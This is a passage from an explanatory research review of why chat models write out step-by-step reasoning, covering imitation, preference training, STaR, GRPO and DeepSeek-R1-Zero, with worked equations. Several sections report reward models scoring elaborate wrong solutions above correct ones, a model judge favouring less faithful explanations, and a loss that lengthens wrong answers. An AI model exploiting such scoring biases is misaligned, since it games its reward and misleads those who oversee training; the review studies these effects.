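Researchers can answer some of these questions when the training corpus is open. Anyone can search the Olmo 3 data for a phrase, look up which model generated a labelled dataset, or edit the text and retrain, as Wang and colleagues did when they replaced "okay" with "chicken". Ettinger and colleagues removed overlaps with the pretraining and mid-training text from their zero-RL problems, so that leaked answers would not distort the results. These checks work well for datasets the developers generated themselves, because the author is recorded.

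They work much less well for ordinary web pages. A forum answer from 2024 has no label showing whether a person or a chatbot wrote it, and finding the page in the corpus doesn't show this either. Researchers also can't trace the style of a solution back past the teacher model that wrote it. We know from the OLMo 2 data that GPT-4o wrote the TuluMath solutions, but OpenAI has not published the data that taught GPT-4o to write them that way. Researchers who train small models from scratch on known mixtures can control the training data, but the worked solutions in those mixtures often come from models too.

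### Starting from GPT-2

An older base model avoids much of this problem. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, before chatbots began filling the web with worked answers, so people wrote almost all of its pretraining text. In a June 2026 post, *What If We Knew About RL on Chain-of-Thought in the GPT-2 Era?*, Hugh Zhang trained GPT-2 with supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions and then with reinforcement learning. The model reached about 24% on GSM8K.

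That is slightly above the 20.6% that Cobbe and colleagues got by fine-tuning a GPT-3 model on human solutions, although even the largest GPT-2 has only a quarter as many parameters. The comparison is loose, since the GPT-3 model had a calculator and received no reward-based training. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that a model needs recent web text, full of machine-written reasoning, to learn to solve word problems in writing.

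The experiment is weaker evidence about what was possible in 2019, because Zhang's GPT-2 had a clean pretraining history but was then fine-tuned on solutions from a much newer model that no one had in 2019. The final score also reflects both training stages, so it can't by itself show how much imitation and reward each contributed. A cleaner test of training on human-written solutions would fine-tune GPT-2 on the GSM8K writers' own solutions and then apply the same reward. If the score were also near 24%, using the newer model's solutions would have mattered little.

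### What a thousand solutions can change

Early in 2025, two groups showed that imitating a small set of worked solutions can improve a model that already knows a lot of mathematics. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues, in *s1*, collected 1,000 difficult and varied questions and had a Google reasoning model, Gemini Thinking, write a long solution to each. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these solutions. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from about 27% to 50%, and reached 57% when the researchers made it continue by adding "Wait" each time it was about to stop. Training on the full pool of 59,000 questions gave about 53%, hardly more than the selected thousand. A random thousand gave only about 37%, so the selection mattered, though AIME 2024 has just 30 problems and each one changes the score by more than 3 percentage points.

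In *LIMO*, Yixin Ye and colleagues trained the same Qwen model on 817 solutions and reported 57.1% on AIME 2024. When they trained an older model of the same size, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, on those solutions, it reached only about 10%. The gap must therefore come from differences between the models. Ye and colleagues attribute it to the newer model's richer mathematical knowledge from pretraining. But the newer model had also been trained on far more model-written mathematics, and this comparison cannot separate the effect of mathematical knowledge from that of familiarity with this kind of reasoning.

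Either way, about a thousand examples are far too few to teach a model competition mathematics from nothing, but they are enough to change how it starts a response and how long it continues. In the notation used earlier, they mostly raise p(s | q), the probability of writing steps after a question. The model already has a good p(a | q, s) from its previous training, so its answers improve because it now uses an ability it already had.

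### Structure or correctness?

If the examples mainly teach a way of working, mistakes in them should do limited harm. Dacheng Li and colleagues tested this in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025). They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on long solutions from reasoning models, then repeated the training with solutions they had damaged in different ways. Solutions that ended in wrong answers lowered accuracy by only 3.2 points compared with correct ones. Removing typical reasoning words such as "wait" also made little difference. Shuffling the steps did much more harm, and accuracy on AIME 2024 fell by 13.3 points when 67% of them were shuffled.

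The student probably learned the order of the work, in which each step builds on earlier ones and each check follows the step it tests. The content may still matter. A solution with a wrong final answer may consist mostly of sound steps, as did almost half of the wrong chains that Wei and colleagues read. The student was also a strong model that could already do arithmetic, so it did not need to learn that from the examples. A weaker student might well learn the errors along with the structure. Cobbe and colleagues had good reason to check their answers so carefully in 2021, because the models they were training often got simple sums wrong.

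Later work suggests that the fit between an example's style and the model's own also matters. In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) put solved GSM8K problems in the prompts of three models. Some solutions were the original human ones, and others were correct ones that the model itself had written, either from the problem alone or after the words "Let's think step by step". The table gives the best score with each kind of solution, for prompts of one to sixteen examples.

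| Model | No examples | Human-written examples | Its own, from the problem alone | Its own, after "Let's think step by step" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral-7B, specialised in mathematics | 83.8% | 74.2% | 83.6% | 85.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 88.6% | 87.6% | 89.6% | 91.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 67.3% | 80.3% | 77.7% | 84.4% |

Human-written examples lowered Mathstral's score by almost ten points, while its own solutions did not noticeably lower it. Both sets reached the right answers, so correctness does not explain the difference. Pushkin and colleagues think the drop comes from the model trying to match an unfamiliar style and format. Llama, which has no special training in mathematical reasoning and sometimes opens with a bare answer, improved with every kind of example. The human solutions helped it more than those it had written from the problem alone, but less than those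 it had written after "Let's think step by step". With that phrase and no examples, Llama already scored 81.4%. The solutions were examples in a prompt and not training data, so the results don't show what would happen if Mathstral were trained on the human solutions over many updates. They do show that the explanations people wrote for GSM8K in 2021 are now unfamiliar in style to some models trained on datasets derived from it.

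In some recent training methods, the student model writes the solutions it learns from. Lambert describes one in which developers train several specialist teachers, each with its own rewards, and then combine them into one student model through on-policy distillation. The student writes a solution, and training moves its probability for each token towards the probability a teacher would give. The student therefore learns indirectly from the teachers' rewards. According to Lambert, the makers of DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra both use this method.

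## Why do chat models write out steps unasked, and do human ratings reward it?

Current chat models almost always show their working when given a school word problem with no other instruction. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Dean Ariel, Eyal Hadad and colleagues measured how hard this habit is to suppress. They tested 29 open-weight, instruction-tuned models of up to 35 billion parameters, with any built-in reasoning mode switched off.

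Each model answered every question in three ways. One prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, and another asked for the final answer without any working. In the third condition, the researchers wrote the opening of the answer themselves and stopped the model after at most 16 more tokens, which left no room to reason. That limit is also the cutoff for the long replies described earlier. They also varied the request, with these results on GSM8K:

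| Prompt | Long replies |
|---|---|
| The question, with no instruction about working | 100% |
| A request for the final answer only | 43% |
| A ban on showing working "under any circumstances" | 33% |
| A request for the final answer only, after five examples with bare answers | 4% |

The five examples were far more effective than the ban at stopping models from writing out steps. Only the prompt changed, so most of these models can answer without steps. They write steps by default, but the prompt can override this. Dropping the steps also lowered accuracy under the answer-only request, by an average of 5.7 points with the five examples in the prompt.

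To check how well length tracks reasoning, the team had a language model read 2,525 of the replies and mark those with at least one step that the question did not state, such as a calculation or a deduction. It found such a step in 63% of the long replies on GSM8K, 68% on MATH-500 and 44% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of logic and language tasks. Most of the other long replies only added words, such as a restatement of the question. Short replies almost never contained a step. On GSM8K, then, models wrote out at least one such step in roughly 27% of the replies that were meant to hold only an answer. Two people also labelled 150 of the same replies, and the language model's labels matched each person's about as often as the two people's labels matched each other.

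The most accurate model in the study, Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, was also among the most likely to write out reasoning when asked for only the answer. With its reasoning mode off, it gave long replies to 76% of the questions from GSM8K and 76% of those from MATH-500, and all 80 of the long replies that the judge read contained a reasoning step. In a larger run on MATH-500, asking it to reason step by step raised its accuracy by 16.0 points over answers that the researchers had cut short, but by only 2.7 points over the answer-only request, so its replies to that request already had most of the benefit of reasoning.

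A high rate of long replies can come from a strong habit or from weak instruction-following, and the rate alone doesn't show which. Model size doesn't predict the rate. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model gave long replies to 41% of GSM8K questions and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to 27%, but the largest Mistral model, with 675 billion parameters, gave none. Differences in training seem a more likely explanation, although the study did not test this.

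### The form of the question

Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *Thinking Inertia* that how often models write out steps unasked depends heavily on the kind of answer a question calls for. They tested six models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.4, with the thinking mode off or at its minimum. A language model checked whether the visible text contained an inferential step, and five people who labelled a sample agreed with its labels 98.8% of the time on average. The table gives the share of replies with such a step.

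| Type of question | Thinking off | Thinking off, and told to answer without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 5.2% | 0.1% |
| Multiple choice | 45.6% | 5.4% |
| Open-ended mathematics | 99.7% | 62.0% |

On the open-ended questions, the stricter request lowered accuracy by about 15 points in the five models whose thinking can be switched off completely. Accuracy fell much less on the other two types of question.

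These questions differed in content as well as form, since the yes-or-no items came from reading and general-knowledge tests that need little calculation. Lei and colleagues therefore rewrote multiple-choice questions with numerical answers as open-ended and yes-or-no questions, and tested one model, Qwen3-32B, on all three versions. It wrote out its reasoning on 87% of the multiple-choice questions, 90% of the open-ended ones, and only 37% of the yes-or-no ones, which proposed an answer and asked whether it was correct.

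Lei and colleagues suggest that models write more when a question needs more computation. That probably explains part of the pattern, but checking whether a rectangle's area is 50 takes much the same algebra as finding the area, so the fall from 87% to 37% seems to be due at least partly to the question's form. Imitation could produce this effect, because yes-or-no questions in ordinary text usually get short answers and open mathematics problems often get worked ones. The probability of writing steps after a question, p(s | q), would then vary with the form of q even when the mathematics stays the same.

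### Three possible causes

At least three kinds of training could lead a chat model to write out steps by default: supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on answers that include working, preference training that favours such answers, and training that rewards correct answers, which writing out steps helps the model reach.

These causes are hard to tell apart in a finished model. Ariel and colleagues found that models were more likely to write long replies to harder questions. For every 10 points of difficulty, measured by how often the other models got a question wrong without reasoning, the odds of a long reply rose by a factor of 1.11 on both mathematics sets. A reward for correct answers would produce this pattern, since steps help most where a quick answer tends to fail. But imitating textbooks could also produce it, since they give longer solutions to harder exercises, and so could human ratings,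 since raters may well want to see working only for difficult problems.

Pushkin and colleagues argue that chat models write out steps by imitation, because developers now train them on data with many step-by-step examples. They gave two models a problem about mixing fruit drinks. Mathstral, a mathematics model, wrote six numbered steps and reached the correct answer of 15 litres. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct first answered "16 liters", then worked through the problem and got 15, but continued and finally returned to 16. The researchers chose this problem to show the difference between the models, and they note that Llama sometimes reasons well. Their explanation is plausible, but the two models differ in much more than how many worked solutions they were trained on.

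A better comparison would follow one model through training. At each stage, a researcher would ask questions without requesting steps, count the replies that contain real steps, and repeat the count while asking for only the answer. To identify a cause, the researcher would also have to change one part of the training at a time. Two copies of a model could learn from the same SFT questions and final answers, with the working included for only one copy. Two more copies could train on preference pairs that differ only in whether the preferred answer shows its steps.

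In the closest published comparison, *Balancing the Budget* (2025) fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3 8B on grade-school mathematics, using different mixtures of demonstrations and preference pairs, and measured the average length of the model's answers to 50 GSM8K questions.

| Training after the base model | Average answer, in characters |
|---|---|
| None | 289 |
| 1,000 demonstrations | 426 |
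| 1,000 demonstrations, then 9,000 preference pairs | 446 |
| 10,000 preference pairs only | 568 |

The training answers averaged 457 characters. Training on a thousand demonstrations closed about four-fifths of the gap between the base model's answer length and that average, and nine thousand preference pairs afterwards added only 20 characters. Without demonstrations, preference training nearly doubled the length of the answers, but they often became rambling attempts at reasoning. In this run, the demonstrations had the most influence on the form of the answers, and preference training had a large effect only without them. However, the base model's answers were already far longer than a bare number, so the experiment provides little evidence about what makes a model start to write steps. The sample was also small, at fifty questions.

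Researchers could run the fuller test on Olmo 3. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) studied 13 of its 7-billion-parameter checkpoints: the base model, the Think and Instruct versions after each later training stage, and six models that went straight from the base to reward-based training. Giving them all the answer-only request would show where the habit grows or shrinks. It would not show how a chat model behaves if it has never imitated long reasoning, because the base model had already seen reasoning traces in mid-training. The Instruct line also starts from the Think model's SFT checkpoint, although its own fine-tuning data contain no traces.

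Two experiments show that a reward can lengthen written reasoning when a model already produces some. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025), a model first learned to imitate a mixture of short and fully worked solutions. Rewarding correct answers then made it write fully worked solutions more often. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) trained a base version of Llama 3.1 8B on ordinary chat prompts with a preference-based reward model, and both the model's thoughts and its answers grew longer during training. Because the method requires the model to think before it replies, the experiment can't show whether ratings would have led it to start doing so.

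### How a preference becomes a habit

In RLHF, the reward model has to turn choices between pairs of answers into scores. The standard way to do this is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The score r(x, y) now comes from the reward model, and σ turns a difference in scores into a probability. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of 1 corresponds to winning 73% of comparisons, and a lead of 2 to 88%. To train the reward model, developers minimise −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) over many pairs, where y⁺ is the answer the rater chose and y⁻ is the one the rater rejected.

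The loss does not account for why the rater chose y⁺. If answers with steps win more often, the reward model can lower its loss by scoring steps higher, whether those answers win because they are more often correct, because they are easier to check, or because they look thorough.

The next stage trains the language model to earn high scores without moving too far from where it started. For a given prompt, the quantity to maximise is

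J(p) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · E[ log( p(y | x) / p₀(y | x) ) ]

where p₀ is the model before this stage, p is the model in training, and both averages run over answers sampled from p. The number β sets the price of drifting away from p₀. The best possible p is

p\*(y | x) = p₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, solve this expression for r(x, y) and substitute the result into J. This gives

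J(p) = β log Z(x) − β · E[ log( p(y | x) / p\*(y | x) ) ]

The first term does not depend on p. The remaining average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far p is from p\*. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise, so J is highest when p equals p\*.

Training therefore multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(r/β) and rescales. Suppose the model writes steps in 20% of its answers, every answer with steps scores 1 more than every answer without, and β is 0.5. The factor in favour of steps is e², or about 7.39, and the new share is

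0.2 × 7.39 / (0.2 × 7.39 + 0.8) ≈ 65%

The same lead of 1 has very different effects with other values of β and other starting points.

| Share of answers with steps before training | β = 2 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6% | 6.9% | 99.6% |
| 20% | 29% | 65% | more than 99.9% |
| 80% | 87% | 97% | more than 99.9% |

A modest preference for written-out steps can thus become a nearly universal habit if the penalty for drifting from the starting model is small. A model that starts with zero probability of writing out steps stays at zero, because the formula only multiplies existing probabilities. Real training also stops before the optimum, so steps that are very rare at the start may spread less than the table shows.

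Steps can spread this way even if raters don't care about them. Suppose, as in the earlier filtering example, that 80% of answers with steps are correct and 40% of those without, and that the reward model adds 2 points for a correct answer and nothing for steps. With β = 0.5 and the same starting share of 20%, the optimum has steps in about 33% of answers. So a rise in steps after preference training doesn't show that raters like steps unless the answers being compared are equally correct.

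### What raters and reward models favour

Researchers first worried about length, and by 2023 they had found that longer answers tended to win in preference datasets. Developers of chat benchmarks later began to correct for length and formatting. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues tested length, list structure, jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025).

For each trait, the researchers built 100 pairs of answers to the same question. A language model rewrote an answer to show more of the trait, then rewrote that version to remove it. Each pair consisted of these two rewrites, because rewriting can also change a text in other ways, and both versions should show those changes. Three people judged each pair, and the majority vote counted as the human preference. The researchers compared these votes with the scores of four reward models and the choices of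 three commercial chat models acting as judges.

The models chose the more structured answer in 89.5% of pairs and the wordier one in 60.1%. Across all traits, their choices went against the human majority 39.4% of the time. The reward models' choices differed from people's in only about 15% of pairs for structure, the lowest rate of the five traits, but in more than half for both vagueness and jargon. If the 89.5% figure also holds for those reward models, people must have chosen the structured answer in at least about three-quarters of pairs. The reward models therefore seem to have learned their preference for structure largely from people.

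Bharadwaj and colleagues also looked at 2,500 pairs from the four reward models' training data. When only one answer was structured, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. That corresponds to a Bradley–Terry lead of log(0.655 / 0.345), or about 0.64, which with β = 0.5 would raise a trait from 20% of answers to about 47%. These were ordinary answers, though, and the structured ones may also have been more complete or more accurate, so the 65.5% doesn't establish that annotators chose them for their structure.

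Preferences also depend on who is rating. Movva and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, analysed seven preference datasets and found that a few readable traits accounted for most of the signal, but the preferred traits varied between datasets. Reddit users favoured jokes and informal language, while the annotators of HH-RLHF, a set of comparisons from Anthropic, disliked them. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, studied HH-RLHF more closely and found that length had only a weak effect by itself, so a general rule that raters like long answers would describe these data poorly. Toxicity, signs of refusal and similarity to the prompt also had weak effects individually, but combinations of the four features mattered more. Adding all four to a reward model raised its score for telling chosen from rejected answers from below 0.74 to as much as 0.84,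 where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Lists and length are not derivations

Such results don't show that ratings taught chat models to reason in writing. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* uses "structure" to mean list formatting. In one of its examples, a sentence says that exercise improves heart health, bones and mood, and the structured version gives the same benefits as a numbered list. Neither version contains an inference. A derivation can also be written in plain prose, as many of the GSM8K solutions are. Length is no better as a measure of reasoning, since an answer can get longer by repeating itself.

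Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, came closer by varying detail and correctness separately. For each of 529 mathematics problems, they kept a correct and an incorrect solution from GPT-4o, both in full detail with headings and other formatting. GPT-4o then removed the formatting to make a plain version, and summarised that to make a concise one. With every solution in three styles, the team could pair a plain correct solution with an elaborate wrong one. *Patterning in Practice* (2026), an attempt to remove such biases from reward models, still uses these pairs.

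Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the best reward models of the time, scored the correct mathematics solution higher in only 28.4% of pairs where style favored the incorrect one, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The table gives results for three scorers on the test's four subjects, which are mathematics, chat, code and safety.

| Scorer | Correct answer is more elaborate | Same style | Wrong answer is more elaborate |
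|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 88.6% | 67.1% | 34.9% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |

Most of the scorers resembled the first two, but SOLAR did best when the correct answer was the plainer one. Learning from preferences therefore does not always lead a scorer to rate more elaborate answers higher.

The concise mathematics solutions averaged 319 tokens, the plain detailed ones 500 and the formatted ones 720. A bare answer needs only a few tokens, so even the concise solutions must have included working. Liu and colleagues therefore showed that extra detail and formatting can outweigh correctness, but they did not compare answers that have steps with answers that have none.

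Other tests don't separate style from correctness. *AceMath* (2024) describes two ways of testing reward models on the same competition problems. In RewardBench, a person wrote the correct solution and GPT-4 wrote the wrong one, and the best reward model is over 95% accurate. In RewardMath, GPT-4 has rewritten the correct solution, which is compared with nine wrong ones from models, and most reward models score around 30% or lower. Guessing would give 50% in RewardBench and 10% in RewardMath, which accounts for some of the drop. But the human solutions are also shorter and less detailed, and reward models may have learned to recognise that style. If so, being shorter helped the correct solutions in RewardBench, the opposite of what a simple preference for length would predict.

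*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) broke a reward model's internal activity into separate features and used GPT-4o to describe the texts that triggered each one. One feature that raised an answer's score responded to structured, analytical content involving calculations, programming or mathematics. This could mean that the reward model favours worked steps, but the feature might respond to any technical text.

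In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to compare two answers and propose traits that might explain why a reward model scored one higher. To test each explanation, another model added the trait to the lower-scoring answer and removed it from the higher-scoring one. The explanation passed if the lower-scoring answer's score rose and the higher-scoring answer's score fell. After grouping many such explanations for RM-Mistral-7B, the team listed "sequential procedural breakdown" among its general preferences, meaning that it gives higher scores to answers that set out an explanation in ordered steps.

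This is the most direct evidence here that a reward model can favour a step-by-step form, but it has several weaknesses. The same list includes a preference for answering "plainly and upfront" with little extra commentary. The two preferences could conflict on a word problem, and He and colleagues do not report which is stronger. Only about 45% of even their best explainer's proposals for this reward model passed the two-way test, and language models did the grouping that produced the general list. The rewriter was also told to leave the reasoning and any errors as they were. This helps hold correctness fixed, but adding "steps" may often have meant putting existing content in order without deriving anything new.

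A rater can prefer one answer to another even when an automatic check would score them the same. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), GPT-4o acted as a reward model and chose between replies with the same final answer. It favoured the one with the less faithful explanation in 63% to 71% of cases. The text before the answer affected its choice, but both replies contained an explanation, so the result doesn't show whether it would prefer a reply with an explanation to one without.

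No published study appears to hold correctness fixed and vary whether an answer includes steps. The evidence supports a narrower claim, that people and reward models often favour lists, that reward models often favour detail, and that at least one reward model seems to favour an ordered procedure. Preference training could have strengthened a habit of writing steps that a model had already learned from demonstrations, but how much it did so is unknown.

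The missing experiment would be simple. For the apples problem, raters would compare "9" with "23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9". They would also compare two replies that give the wrong answer, 10, one with no steps and one that shows a mistaken addition. A further version would pad the bare answer with words that contain no calculation, to control for length. GSM8K could supply many more pairs, and any reward model with public weights could score them too.

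## How can a reward for correct answers alone make written reasoning more common?

Checking only the final answer can make written steps more common if answers with steps are right more often. Suppose a model writes steps in 5% of its answers, and is right 90% of the time with steps and 50% of the time without. Out of 1,000 answers, 50 have steps and 45 of those are right, while 475 of the other 950 are right. If developers use the filtering described earlier, keeping only the 520 right answers and retraining the model on them, steps appear in 45 of those 520, or 8.7%. The effect builds up when they repeat the process.

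Let s be the share of answers with steps, a the accuracy with steps and b the accuracy without. If the retrained model reproduces the rate in its training text, each round multiplies the odds of writing steps by a/b:

s′ / (1 − s′) = (a / b) · s / (1 − s)

In the example a/b is 1.8, and repeating the loop gives these shares:

| Rounds of filtering and retraining | Answers with steps | Overall accuracy |
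|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 52% |
| 1 | 8.7% | 53% |
| 2 | 14.6% | 56% |
| 5 | 50% | 70% |
| 10 | 95% | 88% |

In this example, accuracy rises from 52% to 88% only because the model writes out steps more often, not because it gets better at either kind of answer. As with preference training, a model that never writes out steps will not start. If steps lower accuracy, as they did for the smaller models that Wei and colleagues tested in 2022, the same training removes them.

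The change in one round also equals the covariance between having steps and being right, divided by the average accuracy. In the first round that is 0.019 / 0.52, or 3.7 percentage points. Covariance doesn't depend on what causes the right answers, so anything that tends to accompany them will spread, including a habit of opening with "Okay" that has no effect on accuracy. Researchers have mostly discussed such effects qualitatively. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring them. Its main purpose is to identify which training pressures make misaligned traits more common.

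### Retraining a model on its own right answers

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) turned this loop into a training method. They prompted GPT-J, a base model with 6 billion parameters, with about ten worked examples followed by a new problem. The model wrote out its reasoning and an answer. The team kept the texts that ended in the right answer, fine-tuned the original GPT-J on them, used the new model to write the next batch, and repeated this until accuracy levelled off.

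Each round is ordinary fine-tuning, but Zelikman and colleagues show that the filter makes it approximate training on a reward. The gradient of the expected reward J is

∇J(θ) = E[ r(x, y) · ∇ log p(y | x ; θ) ]

When r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, wrong answers add nothing to the average and right ones add exactly what next-token training on them would. STaR differs in that it takes many gradient steps on each batch and uses the model's single most likely output for each problem instead of random samples. A habit with a probability of 5% would seldom show up in most-likely outputs, so STaR needed the worked examples in the prompt to put steps into the answers. The filter then selected among those steps.

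Before training, GPT-J got less than 1% of two-digit sums right, even with worked examples in the prompt. After 16 rounds, it scored 89.5% on sums of two numbers with up to five digits, while a version fine-tuned on 10,000 sums without written steps scored 76.3%. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life, the method scored 72.5%, 12.5 points more than fine-tuning GPT-J to answer directly.

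A problem that the model always gets wrong contributes nothing to this loop. Zelikman and colleagues therefore gave the model the right answer to each problem it had failed, asked for reasoning that led to that answer, and trained the model on the reasoning as if it had not been given the answer. The loop still needs some success at the start, and GPT-2 could not get started even on arithmetic. Hugh Zhang's later GPT-2 experiment avoided this obstacle by fine-tuning on worked solutions before applying any reward.

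The filter also assumes that reasoning which reaches a right answer is probably sound. *Certified Deductive Reasoning with Language Models* (2023) points out that this assumption holds for arithmetic but fails for much of logic. Bad reasoning gets a true-or-false question right about half the time, so even if sound reasoning is always right, each round of filtering only doubles the odds that the reasoning is sound. On a problem with a numerical answer, where bad reasoning might succeed one time in fifty, the odds would rise fiftyfold. The paper also reports two rounds of STaR on logic puzzles with LLaMA 13B, a base model from Meta. Training on all the right answers taught the model faulty reasoning that generalised poorly. Training only on answers whose steps a logic tool had certified raised accuracy on new puzzles to as much as 86%.

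### Scoring answers against each other

STaR throws wrong answers away. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, uses them too. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, describe how it works. For each question the model samples a group of G answers, and a checker gives each one a reward rᵢ. The program then computes each answer's advantage, which measures how much better it did than the rest of its group:

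Aᵢ = ( rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards ) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the others.

Suppose a model writes 16 answers to one question, and each earns a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Three of the four answers with written steps are right, as are three of the twelve without. The mean reward is 6/16 and the standard deviation is about 0.48. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.29 and each wrong one −0.77. The advantages add up to 3.1 for the four answers with steps and −3.1 for the other twelve. The update therefore favours written steps overall, although the reward depends only on whether the answer is correct. If all 16 answers were right, or all were wrong, every advantage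 would be zero and the question would contribute nothing to the update.

Comparing answers to the same question also controls for difficulty. Models tend to write more on hard questions, where they are also wrong more often. A filter that pools answers to all questions may therefore keep few answers with steps, even when steps help on every question.

The full objective also limits how far the model moves:

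J = average over i of min( ρᵢ Aᵢ , clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Aᵢ ) − β · D

Here ρᵢ is the answer's probability under the current model divided by its probability when the model sampled it, and D is the divergence from a reference copy of the model. The clip removes the incentive to raise a good answer's probability further once it has grown by a factor of 1 + ε. This slows the spread of rare behaviour. With ε = 0.2, one batch can raise an opening's probability from 0.5 to 0.6, but only from 0.001 to 0.0012.

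### A task where prediction stalls and reward succeeds

*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, by Nikolaos Tsilivis, Eran Malach and colleagues, studies a task simple enough for a proof. The input is a row of bits, each +1 or −1, and the answer is their product, known as the parity. Some training texts give only the answer, while others show the running product first. For the bits −1, 1, −1, −1, 1, a short text gives −1 and a long one gives −1, −1, 1, −1, −1.

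The short form is extremely hard to learn because flipping any one bit flips the answer, and knowing all but one of the bits tells you nothing about the answer. The long form is easy to learn because each new number is just the previous one times the next bit.

The team trained small transformers from scratch on rows of 50 bits, with the long form in a quarter of the texts. After nearly 13 million texts, a model that always took its most likely next token still gave short answers and was right only by chance, half the time. But the same model had learned the long form. When it sampled its tokens at random, it wrote long answers 25% of the time and got them right. The rest were short guesses, so its overall accuracy was 0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 50%, or 62.5%.

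Two tokens explain why the most likely output stayed short. Let p be the share of long texts. The first token of a long text is always the first bit, and a short text also begins with that value half the time, so the first bit is the best guess at the opening token. After it, the model has to choose between stopping and continuing:

P(stop) = (1 − p) / (1 + p), P(continue) = 2p / (1 + p)

Continuing is more likely than stopping only when p is above 1/3. At p = 0.25, stopping has probability 0.6 and continuing has probability 0.4. Tsilivis and colleagues also saw a threshold of about 1/3 in their trained transformers.

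The researchers then switched to a reward for right answers. After a comparatively tiny number of further samples, the model's most likely output was right every time, and its length had grown from 1 to 50. Long answers are always right and short ones are right half the time, so the ratio of their accuracies, a/b, is 2, and each round of filtering doubles the odds of a long answer. One round raises the share of long answers from 25% to 40%, which is past the threshold. Starting from 5%, passing it takes four rounds. The team proved a version of this for a simpler, linear model with a reward that checks every step. The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of how rare long answers are at the start, so the method works unless they become exponentially rarer as the number of bits increases.

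In this experiment, imitation taught the model to write correct steps, and reward made writing them its default. When the researchers applied the reward too early in training, answers could grow longer without becoming correct. Reward also failed in a test on multiplying 7-digit numbers when only 10% of the texts showed the working, because the model had never learned to write out the steps by predicting text.

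In a test closer to ordinary use, Tsilivis and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained base version of Llama 3.2 3B on GSM8K solutions, leaving the reasoning in only 5% of them. GRPO quickly raised its accuracy to that of a model fine-tuned on the complete solutions, and its answers grew longer. Accuracy and length then kept rising, and the text stopped resembling the fine-tuning data. They suspect that the model was by then drawing on its pretraining. Their theory assumes that the training text already contains some correct worked examples, so it explains how written reasoning becomes more common but not where the first examples come from.

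### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the zero-RL model described earlier, was trained by applying GRPO to DeepSeek-V3 Base for 10,400 updates, each using 32 questions with 16 sampled answers per question. Training raised its AIME 2024 score from 15.6% to 77.9%, and a vote among several answers raised it further to 86.7%. The average length of its answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. Reward also added a good deal when imitation came first. For DeepSeek-R1, Guo and colleagues first fine-tuned the same base model on written reasoning, which brought its score to 59.0%, and reward-based training then raised it to 74.0%.

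The experiment is weaker evidence about the habit of writing steps, because the prompt and the format reward also called for them. The growth in length is better evidence, and Guo and colleagues attribute it to "intrinsic adaptation". But length also depended on the limit they set. When they raised the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens at update 8,200, both length and accuracy jumped. An answer that reaches the limit before giving its result gets no accuracy reward, so the old limit had probably been penalising long attempts.

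The DeepSeek-R1 paper also describes an "aha moment", when the word "wait" suddenly became more frequent. In one example, the model breaks off its algebra, writes that it has reached an aha moment, and begins to re-evaluate the problem. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), Zichen Liu and colleagues disputed how new this behaviour was. They found self-reflection in the answers of DeepSeek-V3 Base, before any reward-based training. Rewarding correct answers could then have made an existing behaviour more common wherever it appeared in those answers.

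Their second objection is that GRPO, as first published, divides each answer's contribution to the loss by its number of tokens. In the group of 16 above, a wrong answer of 100 tokens receives a push of −0.0077 per token, and a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens only −0.00077. Because longer wrong answers are penalised less per token, training can lengthen wrong answers without improving accuracy. Among right answers, the same division favours the shorter ones. When Liu and colleagues removed both this division and the division by the standard deviation, wrong answers grew much less and accuracy did not suffer. Some of the growth in length that people had read as deeper thought may therefore have come from the formula. We can't be sure how much of R1-Zero's growth did, because the objective that Guo and colleagues print treats each answer as a unit and doesn't show a division by length.

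### Ring-Zero and a loss chosen for length

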